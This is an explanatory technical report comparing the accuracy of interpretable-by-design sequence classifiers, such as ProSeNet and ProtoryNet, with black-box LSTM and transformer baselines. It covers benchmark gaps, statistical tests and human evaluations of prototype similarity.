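# The accuracy cost of interpretable-by-design text and sequence classifiers

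## The classifiers compared and how an accuracy gap is measured

Sequence classification is the task of assigning one label from a fixed list to a string of symbols, such as the words of a film review or the letters of a stretch of DNA. Neural networks are good at it, but people can seldom follow the computation that leads from the string to the label. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that are interpretable by design, meaning that the explanation a user sees is a step in the computation that produces the prediction. Requiring this step limits what a network can compute, so it may make more mistakes than an unrestricted model. The number of extra mistakes is its accuracy cost. Some researchers hold that this cost is avoidable, while others assume there will be one. The measured cost depends a good deal on which unrestricted model researchers choose for the comparison.

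Most of the measurements come from text. In sentiment classification, the input is a piece of opinion and the label is usually positive or negative. For example, "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy" would count as positive. In natural language inference, the input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither holds. In one pair that *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reprints from the best-known dataset, the premise is that two men are on a roof with snow shovels, the hypothesis is that they are clearing snow, and the label is entailment. The hypothesis that the men are brothers would be neutral. Clearing snow doesn't strictly follow from the premise, since the men might be resting, but the labels record what annotators found natural to conclude. No classifier should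 therefore be expected to agree with all of them.

Biological sequences use a smaller alphabet, with four letters for DNA and RNA and twenty amino acids for proteins. The label is a property of the molecule, such as whether a particular regulatory protein binds anywhere in a 200-letter stretch of DNA. Much of the evidence for such a label can come from a motif, a short recurring pattern. The TATA-binding protein, for example, binds most readily to stretches similar to TATAAA.

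### The black boxes

Researchers compare an interpretable classifier with an unrestricted model, called the black-box baseline, which belongs to one of three families of network. In all three, an encoder turns the sequence into vectors of numbers, and the rest of the network maps those vectors to a probability for each label.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory vector. At each step, learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to erase and how much of the new symbol to add. After the last symbol, a final layer computes the label from the memory.

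A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides a set of filters along the sequence. Each filter is a pattern of weights a few symbols wide, and it gives a high score wherever the sequence fits the pattern. A pooling step then summarizes each filter's scores, for example by keeping only the highest, and the final layer combines the results in a weighted sum.

A transformer updates every position in a sequence at once. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of information from all positions, and the network computes the weights from the content. Transformers became dominant in text because of pretraining, in which the network trains on a huge body of ordinary text before it sees any labelled examples. In the most common form of pretraining, according to *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), the network learns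 to predict the 15–30% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that are hidden from it. Researchers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on the labelled task. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders of this kind. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers too, but they can also classify from a written instruction without fine-tuning.

These networks are called black boxes because they are hard to interpret, even though anyone can print out their weights. RoBERTa-large has 355 million weights, and the vectors it produces have no assigned meaning. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "joy" also carries information about "drags" and "but", so it is unclear even which word a given number is about.

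### Explanations inside and outside the computation

One response is to leave the black box as it is and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the trained model's prediction. LIME, for example, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output.

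Such an account can look right and still be wrong. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties of explanations in *ERASER*, a benchmark for classifiers that point to their evidence. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people would have marked as evidence, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. One of their tests of faithfulness deletes the marked passage and measures how far the predicted probability falls. If it barely falls, the model was not relying on the passage. Many papers once presented attention weights as explanations, but these weights are not generally considered faithful. DeYoung and colleagues suggest this is because the encoder has already combined information from different words by the time the weights apply.

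Interpretable-by-design models try to rule out this mismatch by construction. They do so by restricting the network in one of several ways:

- A prototype classifier, such as the recurrent network ProSeNet, compares the input with stored training examples and predicts from the similarities.
- A classifier with a selected passage, or rationale, first picks out part of the input and then predicts from that part alone.
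- An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature or pattern and adds the contributions up.
- A concept bottleneck model scores the input on properties that people have named, such as "service" or "food" in a restaurant review, and predicts from those scores only.
- A rule-based model predicts by checking explicit conditions of the form "if this pattern occurs and that one does not".

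Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, divide the field slightly differently, grouping selection and addition under "attribution". Their notation shows how the two are related. The model outputs the sum of α_i(x)·x_i plus a constant, where x₁ to x_N are features of the input. If the coefficients α_i are the same for every input, this is an ordinary linear model. If they vary with the input but can only be 0 or 1, the model is selecting features. Tighter constraints on α make the explanation easier to read but reduce what the model can express.

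Ji and colleagues also note that the x_i are often features that another network has extracted from the raw input. If a classifier adds up ten contributions, a reader can follow the addition, but not how an opaque encoder computed the ten numbers. Two models can therefore both count as interpretable by design even though one exposes nearly the whole computation and the other only its last layer. One would expect the second to lose less accuracy, because the interpretability requirement constrains less of its computation.

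### The benchmarks, and what black boxes now reach on them

A handful of public datasets recur in this literature.

- SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. *FAAST* (2026) gives its size as 67,349 training and 1,821 test examples.
- IMDB does the same for whole film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing.
- Yelp consists of reviews of restaurants and other businesses. One version has two labels and another has five, for the star ratings, and the five-star version is far harder, so a "Yelp accuracy" means little without the version.
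- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, holds 570,152 sentence pairs according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced it.
- MultiRC gives a passage, a question and a candidate answer, and the label is true or false. The passage runs to about 300 tokens, and the answer depends on several of its sentences.

On SST-2, the best fine-tuned encoders score about 97%. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained a family of encoders named Ettin and compared them with older ones. BERT-base reached 93.1%, while ModernBERT-large, DeBERTa-v2-XL and the largest Ettin model all reached 97.1%. Ettin scores rise from 91.2% at 17 million parameters to 94.4% at 68 million and 96.7% at 400 million, but going to a billion adds only 0.4 points. Shtopko and colleagues find that average scores on GLUE, the collection of language tasks that includes SST-2, flatten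 in the same way. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists DeBERTaV3-large at 96.9% on SST-2, and *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) got about 96% by fitting a lightweight classifier to the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open language model.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports a lower figure, 94.5% on SST-2, both for fine-tuned BERT and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in the prompt. This figure is not comparable with scores on the official test or development sentences. The study's three data splits add up to 67,349, the size of the official training set, which contains many fragments of the same sentences, so a random split probably puts pieces of one sentence in more than one part. Recent papers can also have weak baselines. *FAAST* used GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, with its weights frozen, and reached 87.5% on SST-2 with all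 the training data.

On IMDB, two independent measurements from 2026 agree closely. Valdes Gonzalez found accuracies of 94.8% for fine-tuned RoBERTa, 96.2% for GPT-4o and 96.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested twelve language models on 10,000 of the test reviews, with accuracies ranging from 91.8% for a small Mistral model to 96.3% for GPT-5-chat and 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These prompted models were not fine-tuned on the task, but *Poodle* (2025) cautions that a language model might have seen the IMDB data before. The reviews have been public since 2011, so part of the last point or two of accuracy could come from memorization.

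The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on film-review benchmarks of 90–93% for the recurrent networks of the 2010s, 94–97% for fine-tuned transformers and 97–98% for large language models. The last range is higher than either of the direct IMDB measurements, and all three are best treated as rough.

The rise in accuracy over time is clearest on SNLI. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) set a record at the time, with 88.0% from a sequential LSTM model and 88.6% with the help of parse trees. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to 93.1% on the validation pairs. The highest reported figure is 94.7%, which Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, cite for a version of the language model T5 trained further on synthetic data. The previous best was 93.1%,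 according to *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (2024). Prompting is less accurate here than fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini reached 87.9% in Aluguvelly's test from an instruction alone, about the same as the 2016 LSTM, though it is a small model and stronger ones have appeared since.

An interpretable classifier that equals an LSTM at 88% on SNLI misclassifies 12 of every 100 examples, while current black-box models misclassify 5 to 7. Matching an LSTM or a CNN was a real result in 2018, but now it only shows how a model compares with older ones.

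A high SNLI score is also weaker evidence of skill at inference than it looks. Aluguvelly cites an earlier finding that a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% right, because annotators tended to use certain words for certain labels. Black-box models can exploit this pattern, so an interpretable model whose design prevents it from doing so will lose accuracy on SNLI without becoming worse at inference.

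### Two gaps, and the relative rise in errors

Given these reference points, "the accuracy cost" can mean either of two quantities, and papers often do not make clear which they report.

The matched gap is a black box's accuracy minus the interpretable model's when both use the same encoder, data and tuning effort. The best-available gap is the accuracy of the strongest black box known for the task minus the interpretable model's, whatever encoder each uses.

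Suppose a prototype classifier built on BERT-base scores 92.6% on SST-2. Plain BERT-base scores 93.1%, so the matched gap is 0.5 points. The best encoders score 97.1%, so the best-available gap is 4.5 points. The other 4.0 points come from using BERT-base rather than from the prototypes, since the black-box BERT-base classifier also scores 4.0 points below the best encoders.

Only the matched gap measures how much a restriction itself lowers accuracy. Someone choosing a system to deploy cares about the best-available gap, because they don't have to use BERT-base. That gap widens as stronger models are released, so a model from 2019 has fallen further behind every year without changing. The matched gap holds only for the encoder on which it was measured. A prototype layer that lowers accuracy by half a point on BERT-base might have no effect on a stronger encoder, or might lower accuracy much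 more, and only a new experiment can show which.

Even baselines that share a model name can give different accuracy gaps. Ignatev and colleagues cite 90.8% for RoBERTa on SNLI, while Aluguvelly measured 93.1% for RoBERTa-large. Model size probably explains most of the difference. An interpretable classifier with 91% accuracy would show a gain of 0.2 points over the first figure but a loss of 2.1 points against the second.

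Percentage points also hide how much worse a model has become, because near the ceiling there are few errors left to add to. A better measure there is the relative rise in errors:

relative rise in errors = gap / (1 − baseline accuracy)

If a black box is 95% accurate and an interpretable model is 94% accurate, the gap is one point, but the interpretable model makes 20% more errors (6 in a hundred instead of 5). The same one-point gap means 5% more errors when the baseline is 80%, and 34% more when it is the 97.1% that encoders now reach on SST-2. As black boxes improve, a constant gap in points therefore becomes a steadily larger relative increase in errors.

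The measure still understates the interpretable model's disadvantage because it counts errors that no classifier could avoid. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* found that the errors of its twelve language models on IMDB had an average correlation of 0.90, and attributes this partly to ambiguous reviews, such as sarcastic ones, that all the models tend to get wrong together. If three of the five errors per hundred reviews are unavoidable, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94% raises the avoidable errors from two to three, a 50% increase. Nobody knows the share of such reviews or other items in most benchmarks, so this correction usually can't be calculated.

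### When a gap is noise

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.95 and the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, the standard error is 0.0051, or about 0.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a measured accuracy of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 94% to 96%. Many papers instead report accuracy on the SST-2 development set, which has only 872 sentences, and there the standard error at 97% accuracy is nearly 0.6 points. On IMDB, with 25,000 test reviews, it is a little over 0.1 points. The film-review dataset in *ERASER* has only 200 test reviews, so a one-point gap amounts to two reviews, and the standard error at 95% accuracy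 is 1.5 points.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent, which is not always true. In MultiRC, several candidate answers share a question, and several questions share a passage. A model that misinterprets a passage gets several related items wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives for n examples.

For a gap, one might combine the two standard errors as if the models had taken different tests. On SST-2, at 95% and 94%, the difference would then have a standard error of about 0.76 points, and a one-point gap would prove nothing. But the two models classified the same sentences, and a paired test makes use of that. McNemar's test ignores every sentence on which both models are right or both are wrong. It counts b, the sentences that only the black box gets right, and c, the sentences that only the interpretable model gets right. If the models are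 equally good, b and c should differ only by luck. The usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The result depends on how often the models disagree, which can't be calculated from their accuracies alone. At 95% and 94% accuracy, the models make 91 and 109 errors on the 1,821 sentences, so b − c is 18. If b is 40 and c is 22, the statistic is 4.7 and the gap is probably real. If b is 80 and c is 62, the accuracies are the same as before, but the statistic is 2.0 and the gap could easily be chance. Running the test therefore requires the models' individual predictions, which few papers on interpretable classifiers publish.

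Aluguvelly's study is an example of the procedure done properly. Aluguvelly fixed all the test sets before training began, so every model was tested on the same examples, and applied McNemar's test to each comparison. Because 30 tests at the 5% level would be expected to produce one or two "significant" results by chance alone, the study used a stricter threshold of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. On SNLI pairs that Aluguvelly had rewritten with slang, emoji and filler words, RoBERTa-large scored 82.14% and GPT-4o-mini 81.59%. This gap of 0.55 points was not significant, even with nearly ten thousand pairs.

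Paired tests account for chance in the choice of test examples, but not for chance in training. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples, so a different seed produces a different model. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned every encoder with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points on both IMDB and SST-2. That is small, but many reported gaps are no larger. A difference of 0.2 points between single runs of two models is therefore not evidence that either model is more accurate, however large the test set.

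Some studies repeat the experiment on many random divisions of the data into training and test parts, and then treat the results as so many independent measurements. They are not independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* lets one see by how much. It chose models on 80% of its 10,000 IMDB reviews and measured their error on the remaining 20%, thirty times over, with five random splits for each combination of settings and run. For a single chosen model the mean error was 3.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points across the thirty. The formula above gives 0.41 for a test part of 2,000 reviews, so the spread is almost entirely sampling. Anyone who divided 0.42 by √30 would arrive at a standard error of 0.08 points. Yet all thirty evaluations draw on the same 10,000 reviews, and 10,000 reviews cannot fix an error rate of 3.5% more closely than about 0.18 points. (The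 paper itself reports the standard deviation and does not make this division.)

When researchers retrain the classifier for each split, the training sets also overlap. Two random 80% samples share on average 80% of their examples, so the models make many of the same mistakes. A common correction, from Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, adds the ratio of test size to training size to the factor 1/k used to estimate the variance of the mean over k independent splits. For ten 80/20 splits, this raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.35 and nearly doubles the standard error.

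Unequal tuning is harder to correct because the reported scores don't show it. Tuning means choosing a network's settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes over the data. *Seq vs Seq* tried 160 combinations for each encoder and reported the best score on each task. If all 160 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with the standard deviation of 0.2 points that Valdes Gonzalez found between seeds, the best would still score about half a point above the average. A black box with 160 attempts would therefore beat an identical model with one attempt by about half a point, and a reader could mistake that gap for accuracy lost to interpretability.

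Unequal tuning can just as easily favour the interpretable model, since the people who propose it have more reason to tune it well than to work on the baseline. A neglected baseline can fail outright. In some of Aluguvelly's runs, RoBERTa-large scored 33.8% on SNLI, no better than guessing among three labels, until the author had the learning rate rise gradually at the start of training. The smaller ELECTRA model trained without this change. Milder handicaps are more common. *Poodle* discloses that its BERT model received no tuning and only the first 256 tokens of each review, while the large language model received 1,024. When authors copy baseline scores from earlier publications, as *NeoBERT* did from six papers, nobody has equalised the tuning effort, so the difference between two such scores is not a matched gap even if the models are the same size.

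## Prototype layers on recurrent networks

A prototype classifier supports its label by comparing the input with stored cases. For example, it labels a review negative because the review is close to stored negative reviews. Computer programs reasoned from past cases long before neural networks were common, and neural networks added a learned measure of closeness. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the image classifier on which the recurrent versions are based. Its encoder turns an image into a vector, a prototype layer computes the squared distance from this vector to each of a few stored vectors, and a weighted sum of the distances gives a score for each class. A decoder network turns the stored vectors back into images that people can look at.

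On two image datasets, the prototype model was almost as accurate as a regular convolutional network. On 10,000 handwritten digits, it reached 99.22% and the regular network 99.23%, a difference of one image. On pictures of cars seen from eleven angles, the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%. That is also a difference of one image, because the test set had only 154 images, which is far too few to detect a loss of one or two percentage points.

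### From a review to a label

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming et al., 2019) applies this design to sequences. Its model, ProSeNet, computes a label in four steps.

1. A recurrent encoder processes the sequence. It is usually an LSTM or a Bi-LSTM, which runs over the sequence in both directions. Its final state is a vector e.
2. The prototype layer compares e with k stored vectors p₁ to p_k. The similarity to prototype i is a_i = exp(−‖e − p_i‖²), which is 1 if the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
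3. Each class c gets the score z_c = Σ_i w_ci·a_i. Training sets the weights w_ci, which can't be negative.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: exp(z_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

The ban on negative weights is meant to make explanations easier to read. A prototype can only count in favour of a class, so an explanation is a sum of supporting cases. A sequence unlike every prototype therefore gets scores near zero for all classes, and the model spreads probability evenly over the labels.

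Ming and Qu give the example of a restaurant review that praises the food, cleanliness, staff and atmosphere. ProSeNet's explanation consists of three positive prototypes. The distances in this table are derived from the similarities.

| Prototype (shortened) | Distance | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent food, nice, was amazing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
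| great food service, favorite | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| great food great service, great | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |

The contributions add up to 3.61. The third prototype is the least similar but contributes the most because its weight is the largest. If no other prototype contributed, "negative" would score 0, and the probability of "positive" would be exp(3.61) / (exp(3.61) + 1), or 97%.

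But the paper reports a probability of 1.00, which means at least 0.995 before rounding. That requires a lead of at least 5.3 over the negative class, so prototypes left out of the explanation must have contributed at least 1.7, nearly a third of the minimum. The full sum is faithful by construction, but the three-line explanation omits part of it.

### How training keeps the prototypes readable

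Training on the labels alone would produce prototype vectors that don't correspond to any actual text and often duplicate one another. Ming and Qu therefore add four penalties to the usual classification loss, each with its own weight.

- The clustering term adds up, over all training sequences, the squared distance from each sequence's vector to its nearest prototype. It pulls the data into groups around the prototypes.
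- The evidence term does the reverse. For each prototype, it takes the squared distance to the nearest training sequence, so that no prototype drifts away from the data.
- The diversity term penalizes pairs of prototypes that are closer than a threshold d_min, set to 1 or 2. Each pair contributes max(0, d_min − ‖p_i − p_j‖)².
- The sparsity term is the sum of the weights w_ci. It pushes small weights to zero, so that each prototype supports few classes.

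The first two come from the image model of Li and colleagues, but ProSeNet drops that model's decoder because a decoder for text may turn a vector into a meaningless string. Instead, every four passes over the data, a projection step replaces each prototype vector with the vector of the nearest training sequence. After projection, the sentence shown to the reader is exactly the one whose vector the model uses in its computation.

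A whole training sentence usually contains words that do not matter, so the last step is to search for the subsequence whose vector lies closest to the prototype vector. A 25-word review has over 33 million subsequences, which is too many to try, so Ming and Qu use beam search. They start from the three best sequences, delete one word at a time in every possible way, keep the three best results, and repeat until no deletion brings the vector closer. This cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words on reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids on proteins, without a significant change in accuracy. In the example above, it removed a remark that the restaurant was a little pricey.

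Some of the resulting prototypes capture more than single words. One praises a pizza and then, after a "but", complains about slow delivery. Most of the test reviews closest to it also praise one thing and then complain about another.

### The measured gaps

Ming and Qu compared ProSeNet with black-box models on four kinds of sequence. For each kind, the table gives the most similar black-box model, a recurrent network of the same type without the prototype layer.

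| Task | Measure | ProSeNet | Black box | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, two labels | accuracy | 95.5% | 95.7% (Bi-LSTM) | 10 random splits |
| Yelp reviews, five labels | accuracy | 61.0% | 61.1% (Bi-LSTM) | 10 random splits |
| Proteins, 100 families | accuracy | 97.0% | 97.4% (Bi-LSTM) | 10 random splits |
| Heartbeats (ECG), five types | accuracy | 97.7% | 98.0% (Bi-LSTM) | one split |
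| Vehicle faults | recall in top five | 0.473 | 0.479 (LSTM) | one split |

These come close to matched gaps, although the paper does not report how much tuning each side received. The gaps on the reviews are too small to distinguish from chance. The two-label accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points across splits. If the two models' variations are independent, the 0.2-point gap has a standard error of about 0.15 points after correcting for overlapping training sets. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, scored 95.3%, below ProSeNet.

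The protein result is the best evidence of a real loss. The data came from UniProtKB, a database of expert-annotated protein sequences, with 62,000 sequences for training and 19,000 for testing. ProSeNet's accuracy was 0.4 points lower, which means it made about 15% more errors (3.0 per hundred sequences instead of 2.6). By the same rough calculation, the gap is a little over two standard errors. ProSeNet again beat the ResNet, which reached 96.7%.

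On heartbeats, errors also rose by 15%, from 2.0 to 2.3 per hundred, but precision and recall changed more than accuracy did. Average precision, the share of beats given a label that belong to it, fell from 90.0% to 85.0%. Average recall, the share of each type that the model finds, rose from 89.3% to 92.6%. Accuracy depends mainly on normal beats because they are the majority, while the two averages give every type equal weight. The pattern fits a classifier that finds more of the abnormal beats and raises more false alarms. A cardiologist might well prefer such a classifier. But the comparison used one split and no repeated runs, so the shift could also be an accident of training.

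The vehicle data contain no sign of a loss in accuracy. The task was to predict which of 92 fault codes a car would show next, and recall is the share of the true codes that were among the model's top five. With 2,400 test vehicles, the standard error of each recall is up to 0.01, which is larger than the gap between the two models' recalls. ProSeNet scored slightly higher on mean average precision (0.759 to 0.751), which also depends on how high the model ranks the correct codes.

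Geometry helps explain why the loss of accuracy is so small. On a flat map, the distances to three landmarks that are not in line determine a position exactly, and in a space of m dimensions, m + 1 landmarks are enough. The plain LSTM's vector had 100 dimensions, and the five-label ProSeNet started with 200 prototypes, so the similarities could in principle preserve everything in the vector. The model is restricted mainly by the form of the weights, and the encoder adapts to that during training. The same geometry allows leakage, because the many small similarities that nobody reads can carry label information.

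Two features of the experiments limit how far the result extends. First, the reviews had fewer than 25 words. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) later found, in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, that ProSeNet scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below a plain LSTM on six review datasets, most of them with longer texts. Second, the encoders were small, with two layers of 100 units for the reviews, and learned their word vectors from the reviews alone, so the gaps apply to the recurrent networks of 2019.

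The third is how Ming and Qu divided the proteins. Members of a protein family share an ancestor, so training and test sequences from the same family are always related, but how closely matters. The paper describes random splits and mentions no step to keep close relatives of training proteins out of the test set. In its one printed example, a test protein has the same amino acid as the prototype at 48 of 65 positions. Looking up similar training sequences would be enough to classify such a protein, and a prototype classifier does nearly the same thing. The random splits may therefore understate how much accuracy the restriction would lose on proteins without close relatives in the training data.

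### The number of prototypes

The number of prototypes, k, trades accuracy against readability. In Ming and Qu's experiments, accuracy rose steeply as they added the first prototypes, then flattened past about 40 on Yelp and about 100 on proteins. The protein figure matches the number of families in the data, and with fewer prototypes some families have to share one. Ming and Qu suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until the gain becomes negligible.

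ProSeNet's review classifier had 80 prototypes with non-negligible weights. At 15 words each, they total about 1,200 words, which a person can read in a few minutes. The protein classifier had 200 prototypes, averaging 131 amino acids after shortening, or about 26,000 letters in total. No one can take in that much by eye, so the model that scored 97.0% was far from readable.

Readability and accuracy did not always conflict. The diversity term was meant to reduce repetition for readers, but it also helped the model use its prototypes better. When Ming and Qu removed it, many of the Yelp prototypes became near-duplicates, and accuracy fell on proteins at every setting of k and on Yelp at the larger settings.

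### Every training example as a prototype

Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, turned the dial all the way up. Their classifier keeps every training example and lets all of them vote, each with a weight that depends on its distance from the input:

P(class c) = (sum of a_i over training examples with label c) / (sum of a_i over all training examples)

With the settings used, a_i is the same function of distance as in ProSeNet. Each example counts only toward its own label, so there are no further weights to learn. The encoder for text was a shallow convolutional network with attention, and the baseline was the same network with an ordinary output layer. This table gives mean accuracies over five runs.

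| Text dataset | Ordinary output | Weighted averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity of sentences, two labels | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Stack Overflow question titles, 20 topics | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| IMDB reviews, two labels | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| Amazon reviews, five labels | 74.0% | 73.8% |

The interpretable model is probably less accurate than the ordinary network, by 0.1 to 0.3 points on text. Card and colleagues call the two models indistinguishable on these datasets, which is fair for any single dataset, but the ordinary network was ahead on all four text datasets and on all five of their image and tabular datasets. If the two models were equally good, the chance of one of them leading on all nine would be 1 in 256.

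On IMDB, the interpretable classifier is about six points less accurate than the best prompted language model in Valdes Gonzalez's test. The voting accounts for only 0.1 of those points.

Nobody can inspect the votes of thousands of examples, so Card and colleagues propose showing readers only the nearest ones. The ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full vote 98% of the time on IMDB, but only 85% of the time on Stack Overflow. For about one Stack Overflow title in seven, then, the examples shown favor a different topic from the one the classifier chose.

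### What the learned similarity measures

In both designs, a reader can inspect how the similarities lead to the label, but the similarities come from an opaque encoder. Card and colleagues concede that it is still hard to explain why a training example gets the weight it does. The explanation is useful only if examples that are close together in the encoder's space are roughly the ones a reader would call similar.

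Ming and Qu used crowd workers to test whether ProSeNet's nearest prototype matches human judgments of similarity. Each of the 70 questions showed a review and three prototypes, one of them ProSeNet's nearest and the other two random. Workers picked the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "None of the above", and each question received about 12 valid responses. Excluding questions where "None of the above" won, the nearest prototype was the most popular choice in 61.8% of questions. Individual workers agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time, even after the researchers had excluded workers who agreed less than half the time, so the questions were hard for people too.

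Random guessing would give 33% agreement, but most of the margin above that could come from workers telling positive reviews from negative ones. Suppose half the prototypes are positive, and workers always choose one with the same polarity as the review but otherwise choose at random. In a quarter of the questions, both random options have the wrong polarity, so workers choose ProSeNet's. In half, they choose between ProSeNet's and one random option, and in the remaining quarter they choose among all three. Expected agreement is then ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅓, or 58%. With at most 70 questions, the standard error is about six points, so the study can't show that the nearest prototype was a better match than any other prototype with the right label.

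The researchers then reviewed the questions where workers had disagreed with ProSeNet, revised 13 prototypes, deleted 5 and retrained the model. In a second round, agreement rose to 68.2%, a gain of four or five questions that could be luck. The more solid finding is that changing 18 of the 80 prototypes did not lower test accuracy, which rose by 0.1 points. Users of such a model can apparently discard examples they find unconvincing without losing accuracy.

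There is reason to expect poor matches, because training rewards an encoder for separating the labels. A positive review about sushi and a positive review about parking can therefore end up at the same point without causing an error. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) examined this in ordinary Bi-LSTM classifiers with no prototype layer. They randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two groups, trained a network to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the nearest training example came from the same original class as the input. It did 76% of the time for questions sorted by the type of answer they require, and 53% of the time for news items on four topics. If each group contained two topics, a random example from the correct group would match the news item's topic about 50% of the time.

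In another test, Hanawa and colleagues trained on the original four topics. The nearest neighbour of a headline about an election poll in California was a story about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas. These networks were tiny, with under 30,000 weights, and ProSeNet's clustering term might produce better neighbours. But Hong and colleagues show a similar failure in ProSeNet itself. For a customer's complaint about car trouble after an $800 repair, the nearest prototypes include praise for a supermarket and a glowing review of fried chicken that is labelled "negative". Hong and colleagues picked this case because the prediction was wrong, so it isn't typical. In their survey of 111 people, though, ProSeNet's matches also agreed with readers' choices less often than did those of Hong and colleagues' own model, which matches single sentences.

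The most direct criticism comes from work on images. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a picture with patches of training pictures. It reported that the patches nearest to a prototype mostly show the same thing, such as the heads of albatrosses. But in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), participants judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be close in concept, and 43% of those from the best method in the study. *HIVE* (2021) found a correlation of 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and the scores of ProtoTree, a related model.

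Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed how such a mismatch can mislead. They experimented only with ProtoPNet on photographs of birds, but they count ProSeNet among the models that share the weakness. When they added noise too faint to see, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, while still naming the species correctly. In a second experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species. The network learned to use the traces of compression, but its explanation did not reveal this. Its similarity scores dropped sharply when they supplied the uncompressed version of a test image, which looks the same to a person.

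Hoffmann and colleagues made the matches more robust by training on altered images, but this lowered accuracy. ProSeNet's training included no such step, so its small accuracy gaps do not include any accuracy lost by making its similarities more robust.

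## Prototype classifiers against pretrained transformers

On short reviews, ProSeNet was about as accurate as recurrent networks of its own type. Pretrained transformers soon overtook those networks, so researchers built prototype classifiers on transformer encoders. Most of their papers report little or no loss of accuracy, and some report a gain. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on which black-box model the researchers chose for comparison and how well they trained it.

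### One prototype per sentence

Hong and colleagues designed the ProtoryNet model for reviews that are too long to match as a whole. A ten-sentence review might praise the food, complain about the waiter and conclude that the evening wasn't worth the money, and few stored reviews will resemble it in all three respects. ProtoryNet therefore compares single sentences instead of whole reviews. It computes a label in four steps.

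1. A pretrained transformer, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. The prototype layer computes the similarity between the sentence and each stored sentence as exp(−d/10), where d is the distance between their vectors.
3. The model keeps the highest similarity and sets the others to zero, so one prototype and one number now stand for the sentence.
4. An LSTM processes these matches in order, and a few further layers compute the label.

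Training starts with 200 prototypes, but most of them are rarely or never the closest match. Hong and colleagues removed these and retrained the final layers. Depending on the dataset, 7 to 23 prototypes were enough to keep the same accuracy. The 15 that remained for Yelp fit on half a page and include "I love this place" and "Food was terrible". ProSeNet's review classifier had 80 prototypes, each as long as a short review.

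ProtoryNet sometimes matches a sentence to a poorly fitting prototype. In one positive Yelp review, the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matches a prototype about taking one's money to a place with better service. That prototype has a sentiment score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). ProtoryNet still labels the review correctly, because the other four sentences match positive prototypes.

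Hong and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version, in which the encoder continues to train on the reviews with the rest of the model, and a frozen version, in which the encoder doesn't change. The black boxes were an LSTM and DistilBERT (a smaller, faster relative of BERT). The table also includes a bag-of-words model, a logistic regression on word frequencies that ignores word order.

| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, fine-tuned | ProtoryNet, frozen | ProSeNet | LSTM | Bag of words |
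|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
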